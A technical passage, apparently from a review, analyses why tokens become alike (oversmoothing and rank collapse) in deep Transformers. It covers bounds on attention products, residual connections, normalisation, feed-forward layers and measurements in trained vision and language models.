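The product is often an overestimate. Two steps with the example matrix give a bound of 0.35² = 0.1225, while κ(Â²) is exactly 0.1. Rola (2026) notes in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* that κ is never smaller than the size of the second-largest eigenvalue. That size is 0.27 here, and it sets the long-run rate for a fixed matrix.

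The deviation from the mean would not work as well here, because a single averaging step can increase it. Suppose one token out of ten has the value 1 and the rest have 0, so the deviation is 0.95. If five tokens then place 90% of their attention weight on that token and the other five place almost none on it, the deviation rises to about 1.42, although the spread falls to 0.9.

When the attention matrix changes from layer to layer, positive weights alone do not guarantee that all tokens converge to the same value. For example, if two tokens each give the other a weight of 1/(2(ℓ+1)²) in layer ℓ, the weights are 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on. The layers then multiply the difference between the tokens by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. The product of these factors approaches ½ from above, so more than half of the original difference remains after any number of layers.

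The spread does vanish if κ stays below a fixed number less than 1 in every layer. Biccari and colleagues show that κ ≤ 1 − nδ if every weight is at least δ, so a positive δ shared by all layers is enough. This bound improves on the factor 1 − 2δ above when there are more than two tokens. In the example, where n = 3 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.7, twice the true value. The bound is poor for long sequences, where many weights are close to zero.

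A small κ means that the rows are nearly equal, whatever they contain. κ is zero if all tokens spread their attention evenly, and also if they all attend only to token 1. Biccari and colleagues prove that every row lies within an L1 distance of 2κ(n − 1)/n of the average row, so when κ is small, the average row closely approximates every row of the matrix.

### The residual as a lazy walk

A simple way to include the residual connection is to replace Â with ½(I + Â). The random walker then stays at the current token with probability ½ and otherwise moves according to Â. Probability theorists call this a lazy walk. Attention rollout is the product of these matrices over the layers,

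R = ½(I + Â_L) ⋯ ½(I + Â_1),

where each Â is the average over the heads of its layer. R is row-stochastic, and R_ij is the total weight that output token i places on input token j. Multiplying out the product gives an average over all 2^L ways of skipping some layers and using the others.

The identity matrix has κ = 1, since no two of its rows overlap. Biccari and colleagues show that averaging it with Â gives at most the average of the two coefficients:

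κ(½(I + Â)) ≤ ½(1 + κ(Â)).

Rola found that the two sides are equal exactly when some pair of tokens i and k has rows as far apart as any in Â, with Â_ii ≥ Â_ki and Â_kk ≥ Â_ik. These inequalities mean that each token gives itself at least as much weight as the other token gives it. The extra self-weight then adds to the difference between their rows instead of cancelling part of it.

In the example, the rows of tokens 1 and 2 are the farthest apart. Token 1 gives itself a weight of 0.5 and receives 0.3 from token 2, while token 2 gives itself 0.6 and receives 0.25 from token 1. The condition holds, so the lazy matrix has κ = (1 + 0.35)/2 = 0.675. Over twelve layers, the spread is guaranteed to shrink to at most 0.9% of its original size, compared with about three millionths without the residual. The limit is still 8/23, because a row that Â leaves unchanged is also unchanged by ½(I + Â).

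The inequality can be very loose when the condition fails. If two tokens each give themselves a weight of 0.01 and the other 0.99, they nearly swap features at every step, and κ = 0.98. The lazy matrix has rows (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), so the bound is 0.99 but its κ is only 0.01, and the residual here makes the tokens alike faster.

Random matrices met Rola's condition in only 24–30% of cases. The image model DINOv2 met it for nearly every image and layer when Rola counted only the image patches. Even then, the bound on the rollout was five to thirty times too large. The excess came from multiplying the coefficients of separate layers and from averaging the rollouts of many images.

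Biccari and colleagues prove that κ also has a lower limit: κ(½(I + Â)) ≥ (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)) for any Â. For 128 tokens this is 0.496, so no single layer of a rollout is guaranteed to shrink the spread by much more than half.

### When the features determine the graph

So far the matrices could be any row-stochastic matrices. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) showed that tokens can become alike much faster when each layer computes its matrix from the tokens' features.

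Write each token's features as x_i = c + r_i, where c is a vector common to all tokens and r_i is token i's deviation from it. Let W_QK be the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix. Apart from the factor 1/√d_k, the score between tokens i and j is

x_i W_QK x_jᵀ = c W_QK cᵀ + r_i W_QK cᵀ + c W_QK r_jᵀ + r_i W_QK r_jᵀ.

Softmax cancels c W_QK cᵀ and r_i W_QK cᵀ, because they add the same amount to every score in row i. The term c W_QK r_jᵀ gives some tokens higher scores than others, but by the same amount in every row. Only r_i W_QK r_jᵀ depends on both tokens, so only it makes the rows of the attention matrix differ.

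If the deviations become ten times smaller, this last term becomes a hundred times smaller, and so do the differences between the rows of Â. The output is ÂX = 1c + ÂR, where 1 is a column of ones and R has the rows r_i, so two tokens' outputs differ by the difference between their rows of Â, multiplied by R. The row difference is a hundred times smaller and R is ten times smaller, so the output difference is a thousand times smaller. Each layer therefore roughly cubes the deviation, up to a constant.

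Theorem 2.2 of Dong and colleagues makes this precise for L layers with one head each. They measure a matrix by ‖M‖_{1,∞}, the square root of its largest absolute column sum times its largest absolute row sum. Let res(X) be the deviation matrix R with c chosen to make it as small as possible, let W_V be the value matrix, and suppose that ‖W_QK‖₁ ‖W_V‖_{1,∞} ≤ β in every layer, where ‖·‖₁ is the largest absolute column sum. Then

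‖res(output)‖ ≤ (4β/√d_k)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X)‖^(3^L).

The exponent 3^L comes from cubing L times. Each layer also cubes the constants from earlier layers, which gives the sum 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^(L−1) = (3^L − 1)/2. Dong and colleagues call this a cubic rate, or doubly exponential convergence. Products of stochastic matrices usually converge by a constant factor per layer, which is linear in this terminology but exponential in the number of layers.

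Dong and colleagues state the condition as 4β < √d_k together with a small initial deviation. A smaller value of C = 4β/√d_k can compensate for a larger initial deviation, and vice versa, because the bound equals (√C · ‖res(X)‖)^(3^L) / √C, which tends to zero as L grows exactly when √C · ‖res(X)‖ < 1. If C = 1, an initial deviation of 0.5 gives bounds of 0.125, 0.002 and 0.000000007 for one, two and three layers. An initial deviation of 1.1 gives 1.3, 2.4 and 13, so in that case the bound does not show that the deviation shrinks.

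A case with two tokens allows an exact calculation. Let their single features be r and −r, and let the query, key and value matrices and d_k all equal 1. Token 1 scores itself r² and the other token −r², so softmax gives it a new value of r·tanh(r²). Token 2 gets the negative of this. For this matrix κ = tanh(r²), which is close to r² when r is small. Starting from r = 0.5:

| Layers | Same matrix throughout | Matrix recomputed in each layer |
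|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.0018 |
| 3 | 0.0073 | 0.000000006 |

The theorem's condition is stricter than necessary, since it excludes this starting point, where √C · ‖res(X)‖ is 1.41. Some condition is still necessary, because starting from r = 3, each token attends almost entirely to itself, and the first layer reduces r by only about one part in 33 million. The rapid collapse would begin only after roughly a million layers.

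The published proof has gaps. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) notes that the proof needs the terms r_i W_QK r_jᵀ/√d_k in a row to differ by at most 1, an assumption Dong and colleagues confirmed they had left out. The paper also gives a counterexample to one of the inequalities, in which the left side is 4 and the right side is 3. Correcting the inequality multiplies one of the two sums in the norm by up to n, and so the theorem's constant by up to √n. This makes the condition stricter for long sequences, but the rate stays cubic.

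With H heads per layer, the output is a sum over H^L paths, where Dong and colleagues define a path as a choice of one head from each layer. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but the deviation shrinks doubly exponentially, so extra heads do not prevent the collapse. The bound with H heads has 4βH in place of 4β.

Dong and colleagues also trained a single attention layer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, then applied it repeatedly to its own output. Without a residual connection or feed-forward layer, the two points converged instead of following their arcs. The effect weakened as the hidden dimension rose from 32 to 128, and was hardly visible at 128. This fits the theorem, because wider layers generally had a larger β.

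Replacing softmax with Sinkhorn's algorithm, as in the Sinkformers of Sander and colleagues, does not remove the cubic rate. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, derive the bound

‖res(output)‖₂ ≤ λβ/√(n d_k) · ‖res(X)‖₂³

for one layer, where λ is at most 1 and β now bounds the weights in the ordinary matrix 2-norm. They obtain it by replacing Sinkhorn's algorithm with a linear approximation, so it applies only when the scores are small. Sinkhorn's algorithm changes the limiting weights to 1/n for every token, but the differences between rows still come from r_i W_QK r_jᵀ. In trained models, Lapenna and colleagues did find a slower loss of rank with Sinkhorn's algorithm than with softmax.

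### Why the rate is sometimes only exponential

Wu and colleagues prove a weaker rate under broader conditions. Their theorem covers graph attention networks and also attention on a complete graph. It requires a connected graph with a self-loop at every node (or one that is not bipartite), a continuous scoring function, and weight matrices whose products stay bounded even after every entry is replaced with its absolute value. For layers without a non-linear function, it gives

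μ(X after t layers) ≤ C₁ qᵗ, with q < 1.

The first step of the proof is that the features stay bounded, so the scores do too. Softmax then gives every edge at least a fixed positive weight ε in every layer, which rules out the earlier example of two tokens that attend to each other less and less. After enough layers, every node's features include a contribution from every other node, and the differences between nodes' features shrink by at least a fixed factor.

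This theorem is consistent with the cubic rate because it only gives an upper bound, so convergence can be faster. It also doesn't require the initial deviation to be small. In the two-token case, it applies when starting from r = 3, but with q extremely close to 1. The theorem of Dong and colleagues describes the rapid collapse at the end.

The cubic rate generally does not occur on a sparse graph. It arises because the rows of Â become equal as the features do, but nodes with different neighbours keep different rows even when all features are the same. A causal mask also keeps the rows different. Once the first two tokens of a text have nearly equal features, token 2 splits its attention about equally between itself and token 1, so the gap between them only halves in each layer. Dong and colleagues assume that every token can attend to every other, so their theorem does not cover models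 that generate text.

*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) shows that, even with a mask, attention alone makes all tokens alike at an exponential rate if there is one token that every other token can attend to, directly or through intermediate tokens over several layers. Under a causal mask, this is the first token. The bound on the differences between tokens shrinks by a factor of (1 − εʳ)^(1/r) per layer, where ε is the smallest weight on an edge that the mask allows and r is the number of steps needed to reach the most distant token. With ε = 0.1, the factor is 0.9 for r = 1 and 0.995 for r = 2, so masks that restrict attention to nearby tokens can delay the collapse considerably.

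Wu and colleagues also compare attention with graph convolution. They show that their q is at least as large as the factor by which a GCN on the same graph shrinks differences, and suggest that attention may therefore collapse more slowly. A larger upper bound does not prove this, but their experiments support it. When they trained 128-layer networks of both kinds on six datasets, the deviation fell exponentially in both, but faster in the GCNs.

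The lazy walk also rules out the cubic rate. Even if all rows of Â were equal, so that attention alone made the tokens identical in one step, ½(I + Â) would keep half of each token's old features and add the same vector to every token. The spread would therefore halve at each layer. In this simplified model, the residual connection slows the collapse from doubly exponential to exponential, but the tokens still become alike.

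## Which parts of the Transformer block can keep tokens distinct?

Repeated averaging makes tokens alike, but the value-output matrices and residual connections in a Transformer block can together make the differences between tokens outgrow what the tokens share. The effects of normalisation and the feed-forward layer depend on the weights and on how one measures similarity.

### The residual connection with value weights

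Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, analysed the layer X + ÂXW, where W is the value-output matrix of a single head. They assume that Â and W are the same in every layer, and they leave out normalisation and the feed-forward layer. Suppose that u is a column of n numbers with Âu = λ_A u, and that v is a row of d numbers with vW = λ_H v. If token i has the features u_i v, then X = uv and the layer returns

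uv + (Âu)(vW) = (1 + λ_H λ_A) uv.

The layer multiplies this pattern by 1 + λ_H λ_A. H is the transpose of W, so the two have the same eigenvalues. If Â and W are diagonalisable, any X is a sum of such patterns, and after many layers the pattern whose factor has the largest absolute value dominates.

One eigenvalue of Â is 1, and its patterns give every token the same features. If all the attention weights are positive, every other eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, and its patterns give the tokens different features. Without the residual connection, the factors are λ_H λ_A, so a pattern shared by all tokens always has the largest factor and the tokens become alike. With the residual connection, whether the tokens become alike depends on W.

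The three-token matrix from the earlier sections has eigenvalues 1 and 0.25 ± 0.11i. In this example, each token has a single feature, so W is a number w, and the starting values are x = (1, 0, 0). The shared value is the average of the token values, weighted by the long-run weights π = (8, 10, 5)/23.

| Layers | Features, w = 1 | Spread ÷ shared value | Features, w = −1 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
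| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2.88 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.87 | 0.5, −0.3, −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.38, 0.95, 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.375, −0.25, −0.1 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 3.98, 2.30, 1.84 | 0.77 | 0.275, −0.203, −0.035 | 0.478 |
| 4 | 7.00, 5.06, 4.29 | 0.49 | 0.197, −0.16, 0.005 | 0.357 |

For w = 1, the shared value doubles in every layer. The other factors, 1.25 ± 0.11i, have an absolute value of 1.255, so the differences grow, but relative to the shared value they shrink by a factor of about 0.63 per layer. For w = −1, the shared factor is zero, so the first layer removes the shared value. The differences shrink by a factor of about 0.76 per layer, and a later rescaling could restore their size. In this example, the factors for the differences are larger in absolute value than the shared factor for every w between −1.62 and 0.

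Dovonon and colleagues place all the eigenvalues of Â between −1 and 1, which assumes that they are real. The factor 1 + λ_H λ_A and the main conclusions also hold for complex eigenvalues. If every λ_H is positive, a shared pattern dominates, because |1 + λ_H λ_A| is at most 1 + λ_H|λ_A|, which is less than 1 + λ_H. If every λ_H lies between −1 and 0, a pattern of differences dominates, because |1 + λ_H λ_A| is at least 1 − |λ_H||λ_A|, which is more than 1 − |λ_H|. However, the pattern of differences need not converge, because complex eigenvalues come in pairs with equal absolute values, which makes the differences rotate among the tokens. For example, token 3 changes sign at the fourth layer in the column for w = −1.

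Even when the differences between tokens dominate, the features can lose rank. If a single pattern uv dominates, all the token vectors lie along one direction v, with some pointing the opposite way from others, so they have rank one even though the tokens differ. Dovonon and colleagues show that the rank stays above one in the limit only if several patterns share the largest factor.

To test the theory, they trained models with λ_H restricted to [−1, 0] or to [0, 1]. In a small image model trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled pictures, the negative range reduced smoothing and the positive range increased it on all three of their measures. The effects were weaker and less consistent in a larger image model and in a version of BERT. One reason may be that many Transformers normalise the input to attention, so the normalisation's learned gains multiply W. A gain of −1 on every feature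 turns W into −W and reverses the prediction.

The directions that the attention weights preserve seem to matter more than the weights' overall size. Kalvakolanu (*Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, 2026) cut the attention weight matrices of trained GPT-2 to an eighth of their rank. This lowered the effective rank of the token features at layer 8 from 4.21 to 3.55, but the same cut raised it in untrained models. Shrinking the value and output matrices to the size of the truncated ones, without removing any directions, reproduced only about 17% of the drop. The experiment used only a small set of sentences.

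### How much a skip connection guarantees

With a residual connection, or skip connection, tokens can still collapse for some weights, as the case w = 1 shows. Dong and colleagues prove only that, for infinitely many choices of weights, the deviation after any number of layers is at least as large as at the start. Their example sets all the value weights to zero, so every layer returns its input and the tokens stay distinct, but the layers compute nothing.

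Their ablations give stronger evidence. They ran untrained and trained versions of BERT, ALBERT (a smaller relative that shares weights across layers) and XLNet on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the skip connections, the deviation relative to the size of the features fell rapidly in all three models. The feed-forward layers did little to stop it, but Dong and colleagues caution that removing the skip connections from a trained model gives these layers inputs unlike any in their training. In their experiment with two points on a circle, they trained each variant separately, and adding either skip connections or a feed-forward layer stopped the convergence or drastically slowed it. With skip connections, the points also tended to stay where they were.

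Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, studied networks at initialisation, before any training, and recommend scaling down the output of each residual branch according to the network's depth. Their analysis assumes uniform attention, Â_ij = 1/n. A simplified calculation shows why depth matters. Write X = 1c + R as before, with c as the token mean. Uniform attention averages R to zero, so if α is the scale of the attention branch, a layer returns

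R + 1(c + αcW).

The deviations never change, but the mean c grows. If the entries of W are independent with mean zero and variance 1/d, the squared length of c grows by an average factor of 1 + α² per layer. For 128 perpendicular tokens of equal length and α = 1, the cosine similarity between tokens reaches about 0.97 after 12 layers. With α² = 1/12, the squared length of c grows only 2.6-fold over the 12 layers, and the similarity stays near 0.01. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) likewise recommends scaling each block's output by one over the square root of the depth. It also found that dropout, which sets random features to zero during training, keeps the similarity below 1.

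Noci and colleagues show that collapse at initialisation makes the gradients of the query and key weights vanish. If all tokens have the same features, every weighted average of them is the same, so changing the attention weights does not affect the output and training cannot improve them. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) analyses softmax attention in the limit of infinitely long sequences, without assuming uniform attention weights. It finds that large initial query and key weights cause a different problem, entropy collapse, in which each token attends to very few others. One therefore has to choose the residual strength and the initial weight scale together.

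Small query and key weights make attention nearly uniform, and extra layers of uniform attention add nothing, even with skip connections. By the calculation above with α = 1, L such layers return R + 1c(I + W_1)⋯(I + W_L). A single layer with the value-output matrix (I + W_1)⋯(I + W_L) − I would return the same output. The tokens stay distinct because the skip connections carry their differences through unchanged. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) cites a more general result of this kind, that skip connections can prevent the harms of rank collapse only in combination with large weights.

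*Lambda-Skip Connections* scales the skip connection by λ, replacing X + ÂXW with λX + ÂXW, and gives a sufficient condition on λ for avoiding collapse. *Controllable AI* (2026) reproduces that paper's test on trained versions of ALBERT and of Mamba, a sequence model that does not use softmax attention. The relative deviation at the last layer collapsed only in a narrow band around λ = 0 and recovered as λ moved away from zero in either direction. In the simplified linear layer, changing the sign of λ has the same effect as changing the sign of W, apart from the sign of the output.

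*Force without transmission* (2026) tested interventions on networks with 9 to 11 million parameters during training. Weakening the skip connections made the features collapse, but increasing the weight decay or the initial weights did not when the connections were intact. A loss term added to restore the rank failed because almost none of its gradient reached the attention weights in the blocks that completed the collapse. Restoring the connections brought the rank back, but the networks still performed worse than networks that had not collapsed.

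Transformers can also work without skip connections. *Cutting the Skip* (2025) describes earlier work that trained such models by modifying attention to prevent collapse towards rank one.

### Exact rank and similarity

Cirrincione argues that residual connections prevent rank collapse even without the feed-forward layer. The theorem is that, for almost every input X whose rank is below the maximum, adding the output of attention to X increases the rank.

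This is less informative than it sounds, because "almost every" allows any set of exceptions with zero volume, and the n by d matrices below maximum rank already form such a set. The exceptions include complete collapse, because a residual attention layer keeps identical tokens identical.

Exact rank also fails to detect collapse in pure attention. The three-token matrix Â is invertible, so ÂX always has the same rank as X. If the tokens start with three independent features, the rank is still 3 after twelve rounds of averaging, even though the spread of each feature is by then below a millionth. The rank drops to 1 only in the limit. The bound by Dong and colleagues concerns how close the features come to rank one, and Noci and colleagues consider how closely the tokens align, so neither result conflicts with a theorem that the exact rank stays high.

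### Three views of layer normalisation

After standardising a token's vector, layer normalisation multiplies each feature by a learned gain and may add a bias.

Layer normalisation divides each token by its own standard deviation, which amounts to multiplying X on the left by a diagonal matrix. Dong and colleagues instead write this step as multiplication on the right, which would rescale features rather than tokens. They merge the diagonal matrix with W and argue that layer normalisation plays no role in rank collapse, because multiplication on the right cannot increase the rank. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* points out the error. Multiplying on the left by a diagonal matrix cannot increase the exact rank either, so the conclusion about rank still holds. However, the separate scale factors for each token cannot be merged with W, so the original bound does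 not carry over to the normalised network.

Cirrincione proves that layer normalisation preserves the exact rank if it adds no bias and two mild conditions hold. A stronger claim in the same theorem, about the dimension of the smallest flat surface containing all the tokens, is false. Three tokens on a line that doesn't pass through the origin are a counterexample, because scaling them to equal length moves them onto an arc.

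Shi and colleagues found a role for normalisation by studying the deviation from the mean instead of the rank. BERT normalises after each addition of a residual, an arrangement called post-norm. For a BERT block with h heads, they prove that

deviation after the block ≤ v · deviation before it, with v = (1 + s²)(1 + √λ · h · s)/(σ₁σ₂).

Here s is the largest singular value of any weight matrix, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the smallest standard deviations by which the block's two normalisation steps divide. λ is the largest eigenvalue of Âᵀ(I − 11ᵀ/n)Â, so √λ limits how much one averaging step can leave of the deviation. In the three-token example it is about 0.30. (The paper omits the factor 1/n, without which the matrix in brackets does not subtract the mean.)

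If v < 1 in every layer, the tokens converge. This requires σ₁σ₂ to exceed the numerator, which is itself greater than 1. Shi and colleagues neglect s and compare σ₁σ₂ with 1 at the last layer of trained BERT models. It exceeded 1 for every input from STS-B, a test of sentence similarity, but only for some inputs from two other datasets. With s = 0.5, √λ = 0.3 and 12 heads, however, σ₁σ₂ would have to exceed 3.5. Their measurements therefore do not establish that BERT meets the theorem's sufficient condition for collapse. A v above 1 does not rule out collapse either, because the theorem gives only an upper bound.

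*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* shows that tokens can converge or stay distinct, depending on the value matrices. Its model has one head and no residual connection, and normalisation only scales each token to length one, much like the RMSNorm in many current language models. If the value matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they rotate or reflect all tokens in the same way, the tokens still converge to one point exponentially fast. This result requires that information can travel between any two tokens over several layers, and that the starting vectors are linearly independent. A causal mask violates the first requirement, but the tokens still converge if no two of them start more than 90 degrees apart.

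With other value matrices, the tokens can stay apart. Take two tokens with a causal mask, where token 2 attends equally to both, and let

W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]],

which maps a vector (a, b) to (a, 2a + b). Token 1 converges to (0, 1) or (0, −1), depending on where it starts. Suppose that it is at (0, 1) and token 2 is at (−0.5, −0.866). Their average is (−0.25, 0.067), which W maps to (−0.25, −0.433). Scaling this vector to length one returns token 2 to (−0.5, −0.866). Averaging pulls token 2 towards token 1, W pushes it back, and the normalisation restores the length lost along the way. Token 2 also approaches this position from a whole range of starting points, so the example does not depend on a perfect choice of input.

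More generally, the paper proves that with a causal mask, suitable weights give resting states of every possible rank. In simulations, however, few starting points led to any particular one. The paper also reports tests of versions of BERT on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts. In untrained models, adding normalisation to pure attention kept the deviation well above zero, while skip connections without normalisation made the deviation unstable in the deeper layers. In trained models, normalisation helped only in combination with other parts.

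### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Once normalisation gives every token the same length, the tokens lie on a sphere. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) treats them as particles that move over its surface and replaces the sequence of layers with continuous time. In its basic form, the model is

dx_i/dt = P_i(Σ_j Â_ij x_j), with Â_ij proportional to exp(β x_i·x_j).

P_i removes the part of the movement that points along x_i, which keeps the token on the sphere. The attention average comes from the head, and the continuous movement comes from the residual connection. Tokens attract each other because the value matrix is the identity, and they would repel each other if it were minus the identity. A larger β makes each token attend more to nearby tokens.

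In three or more dimensions, the tokens eventually gather in a single cluster for any β, and they do so exponentially fast if there are also at least as many dimensions as tokens. This agrees with the eigenvalue analysis, in which positive value weights favour the shared pattern. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) also considers other value matrices and proves that their eigenvalues determine what kind of shape the tokens cluster around.

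Tokens may need far more layers to merge into a single cluster than any real network has. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that tokens under a causal mask eventually meet at one point if the value matrix is the identity. In its simulations, however, the tokens rarely got that far and instead stayed in several clusters for a very long time. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024) prove in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* that when a very large number of tokens start out spread evenly over the sphere, they remain for a long time near a regular arrangement, such as one that repeats at equal intervals. The value of β determines which arrangement. In a network of limited depth, attention could therefore sort tokens into groups without making all of them alike.

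### The feed-forward layer

A feed-forward layer applies the same function to every token, so it cannot separate tokens that have become identical, only enlarge differences that remain. Dong and colleagues measure this ability by the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. In their bound for attention without skip connections, a feed-forward layer with Lipschitz constant K multiplies β, their limit on the size of the attention weights, by K.

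The collapse keeps its cubic rate but may start later. In the two-token example from the previous section, attention turned a small deviation r into about r³. If the feed-forward layer then multiplies this by K, the result is about Kr³, which is smaller than r whenever r < 1/√K. With K = 100, deviations below 0.1 still collapse. Dong and colleagues warn that a large Lipschitz constant also makes the model more sensitive to small changes in its input and can make training harder. With a residual connection, the feed-forward layer needs to amplify differences less. In the lazy walk, differences halve in each layer when all rows of Â are equal, so the feed-forward layer only has to double them to compensate.

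Attention can create feature directions outside the span of the original token vectors, because W can map a vector out of that span. Cirrincione's proof about residual connections depends on this, although Cirrincione also says attention cannot do it and assigns this role to the feed-forward layer. The feed-forward layer does apply a non-linear function to each token by itself, which attention does not.

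Non-linear functions can also make tokens more alike. Everett (2026) studied stacks of feed-forward layers at initialisation in *Transforming Rank*. He tracked separate inputs to the network, but a feed-forward layer also processes each token separately. ReLU never returns a negative number, so its outputs share a positive average. With only one weight matrix per residual branch, these averages partly align from layer to layer, with a correlation of 1/π, and their sum grows in proportion to depth. The second matrix in a Transformer's feed-forward layer turns each average in a different random direction, so the sum grows only with the square root of depth. After 512 layers, a single direction held virtually all of the features' squared size with one matrix per branch and 70% with two.

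Everett also found that the position of the normalisation matters. Most current models use pre-norm, which normalises only the input of each branch. The features on the skip connection then grow with depth while each branch adds about the same amount, so later branches change the features less and less. Everett measured the effective rank of the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input, which levelled off under pre-norm but collapsed under post-norm, where each branch keeps its full relative strength. The drawback of pre-norm is that the later layers contribute little.

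Dovonon and colleagues measured how each type of layer in trained models changed the effective rank of the token features. In five image models trained on ImageNet, the feed-forward layers lowered it by 9 to 21 and attention lowered it by 10 to 19, while layer normalisation raised it by 10 to 19. Normalisation can raise the effective rank without changing the exact rank. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an effective rank of 1.36. Multiplying the first feature by a gain of 0.1 turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have an effective rank of 2. In the small CIFAR-100 model, the feed-forward layers raised the effective rank by about 5, and the other two layer types changed it by less than 1.

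## Do trained Transformers make their tokens alike, and does preventing it help?

Tokens grow more alike with depth in some trained Transformers and less alike in others. In large language models, one token vector with a very large norm can make the features look collapsed while the other tokens remain distinct. Several changes to attention that aim to keep tokens distinct improve accuracy, but one that makes tokens more alike also improves it.

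### Encoders and image models

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned 12-layer versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but different training, on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. They then fed the models Wikipedia biographies and measured the mean cosine similarity between tokens. The input tokens differed clearly from one another, but by the last layer the average similarity exceeded 0.9 in ALBERT and RoBERTa.

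Shi and colleagues also compared token similarity with error in an ALBERT model that judged whether two sentences mean the same. Both were lowest for classifiers that read layer 10 and higher for those that read layers 11 and 12, and they conclude that over-smoothing makes the last layers worse. The evidence is a correlation across the layers of one model, in which similarity did not rise steadily with depth.

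Tokens can have a high cosine similarity and still carry the information a task needs. For example, a BERT-style model finds where an answer begins by computing a score w·x_i for each token and applying softmax over the tokens. A vector c that all tokens share adds w·c to every score, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Similarly, the tokens (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but a classifier can separate them by the second feature.

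In 2024, Dovonon and colleagues found that similarity need not rise at all. In four models trained on ImageNet, tokens grew more alike with depth, although the effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models and fell further only in deeper ones. In ViT-Ti, the small model trained on CIFAR-100, tokens grew less alike on every measure. In Crammed BERT, a version of BERT designed for training on one graphics processor in a day, similarity went up and down. Their breakdown of the changes in cosine similarity by type of layer helps to explain the difference:

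| Model | Attention | Feed-forward | Layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | +0.163 | +0.005 | −0.061 |
| DeiT-B | +0.192 | −0.052 | −0.064 |
| ViT-L | +0.072 | −0.058 | +0.002 |
| DeiT3-L | +0.211 | +0.117 | −0.166 |
| ViT-Ti (CIFAR-100) | +0.040 | −0.078 | +0.006 |
| Crammed BERT | +0.263 | +0.111 | −0.274 |

Attention raised the similarity between tokens in all of these models, as the graph analogy predicts, but the rest of the block could outweigh this increase. In ViT-Ti, for instance, the feed-forward layers lowered similarity by about twice as much as attention raised it.

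Training also affects whether tokens grow alike. In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, Zhang and Papyan (2026) trained a ViT-B on ImageNet with the newer DeiT-3 recipe, and the cosine similarity between its tokens stayed low in every layer. The ViT-B that Dovonon and colleagues tested has the same basic design, but its tokens did grow more alike.

### Compression in large language models

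The features of many language models appear to collapse in the middle layers and then recover. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied this in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. They measured it with the entropy −Σ_j p_j log p_j, where p_j is the jth squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. This resembles the logarithm of the effective rank, except that squaring gives large singular values more weight.

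In six models from the Pythia, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Bloom families, the entropy fell when the first token's vector suddenly grew, typically by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Across models, the layer-to-layer changes in entropy and in the vector's size had a correlation of about −0.9. In Pythia, the pattern appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

A theorem explains why one long vector is enough. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others align with the first. Then the largest singular value satisfies

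σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

and its share of the total is at least (M + αR)/(M + R). If M is much larger than R, this share is close to one whatever the other tokens do.

A set of 100 perpendicular token vectors of length 1 has an entropy of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Lengthening the first vector to 100 gives it 99% of the total squared length and lowers the entropy to 0.14 bits, even though every pair of tokens is still perpendicular and no smoothing has occurred.

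Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the trained models resemble this example. In the compressed layers of Pythia 410M, the bound nearly equalled the measured value, and αR was small compared with M. They also removed what the first feed-forward layer adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The token's length then stayed within twice that of the others, and the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Since this change was to a feed-forward layer's output for one token, averaging over the attention graph can't have been the direct cause of the compression.

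In roughly the last 15% of layers, the other tokens' vectors grow until the first token's vector is less than ten times as long as theirs, and the entropy recovers. If the tokens had merged, later layers could not have separated them again (leaving aside masks and positional encodings).

*OrthoRank* (2025) compared tokens directly in five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between the first token and those at positions 91 to 100 rose with depth. The similarity between the token at position 50 and the same later tokens showed no consistent trend. These results are compatible, because two vectors can each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third and still be perpendicular to each other.

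*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) instead argues from theory that deeper layers of language models become progressively more over-smoothed. It uses a result by Shi and colleagues on the distance between the features and the nearest state in which all tokens are equal. It reasons that as this distance tends to zero, the mean cosine similarity between tokens tends to one. That step fails if all the features shrink towards zero, because the distance then tends to zero even if the tokens still point in different directions. The Llama measurements don't show ordinary tokens steadily converging either.

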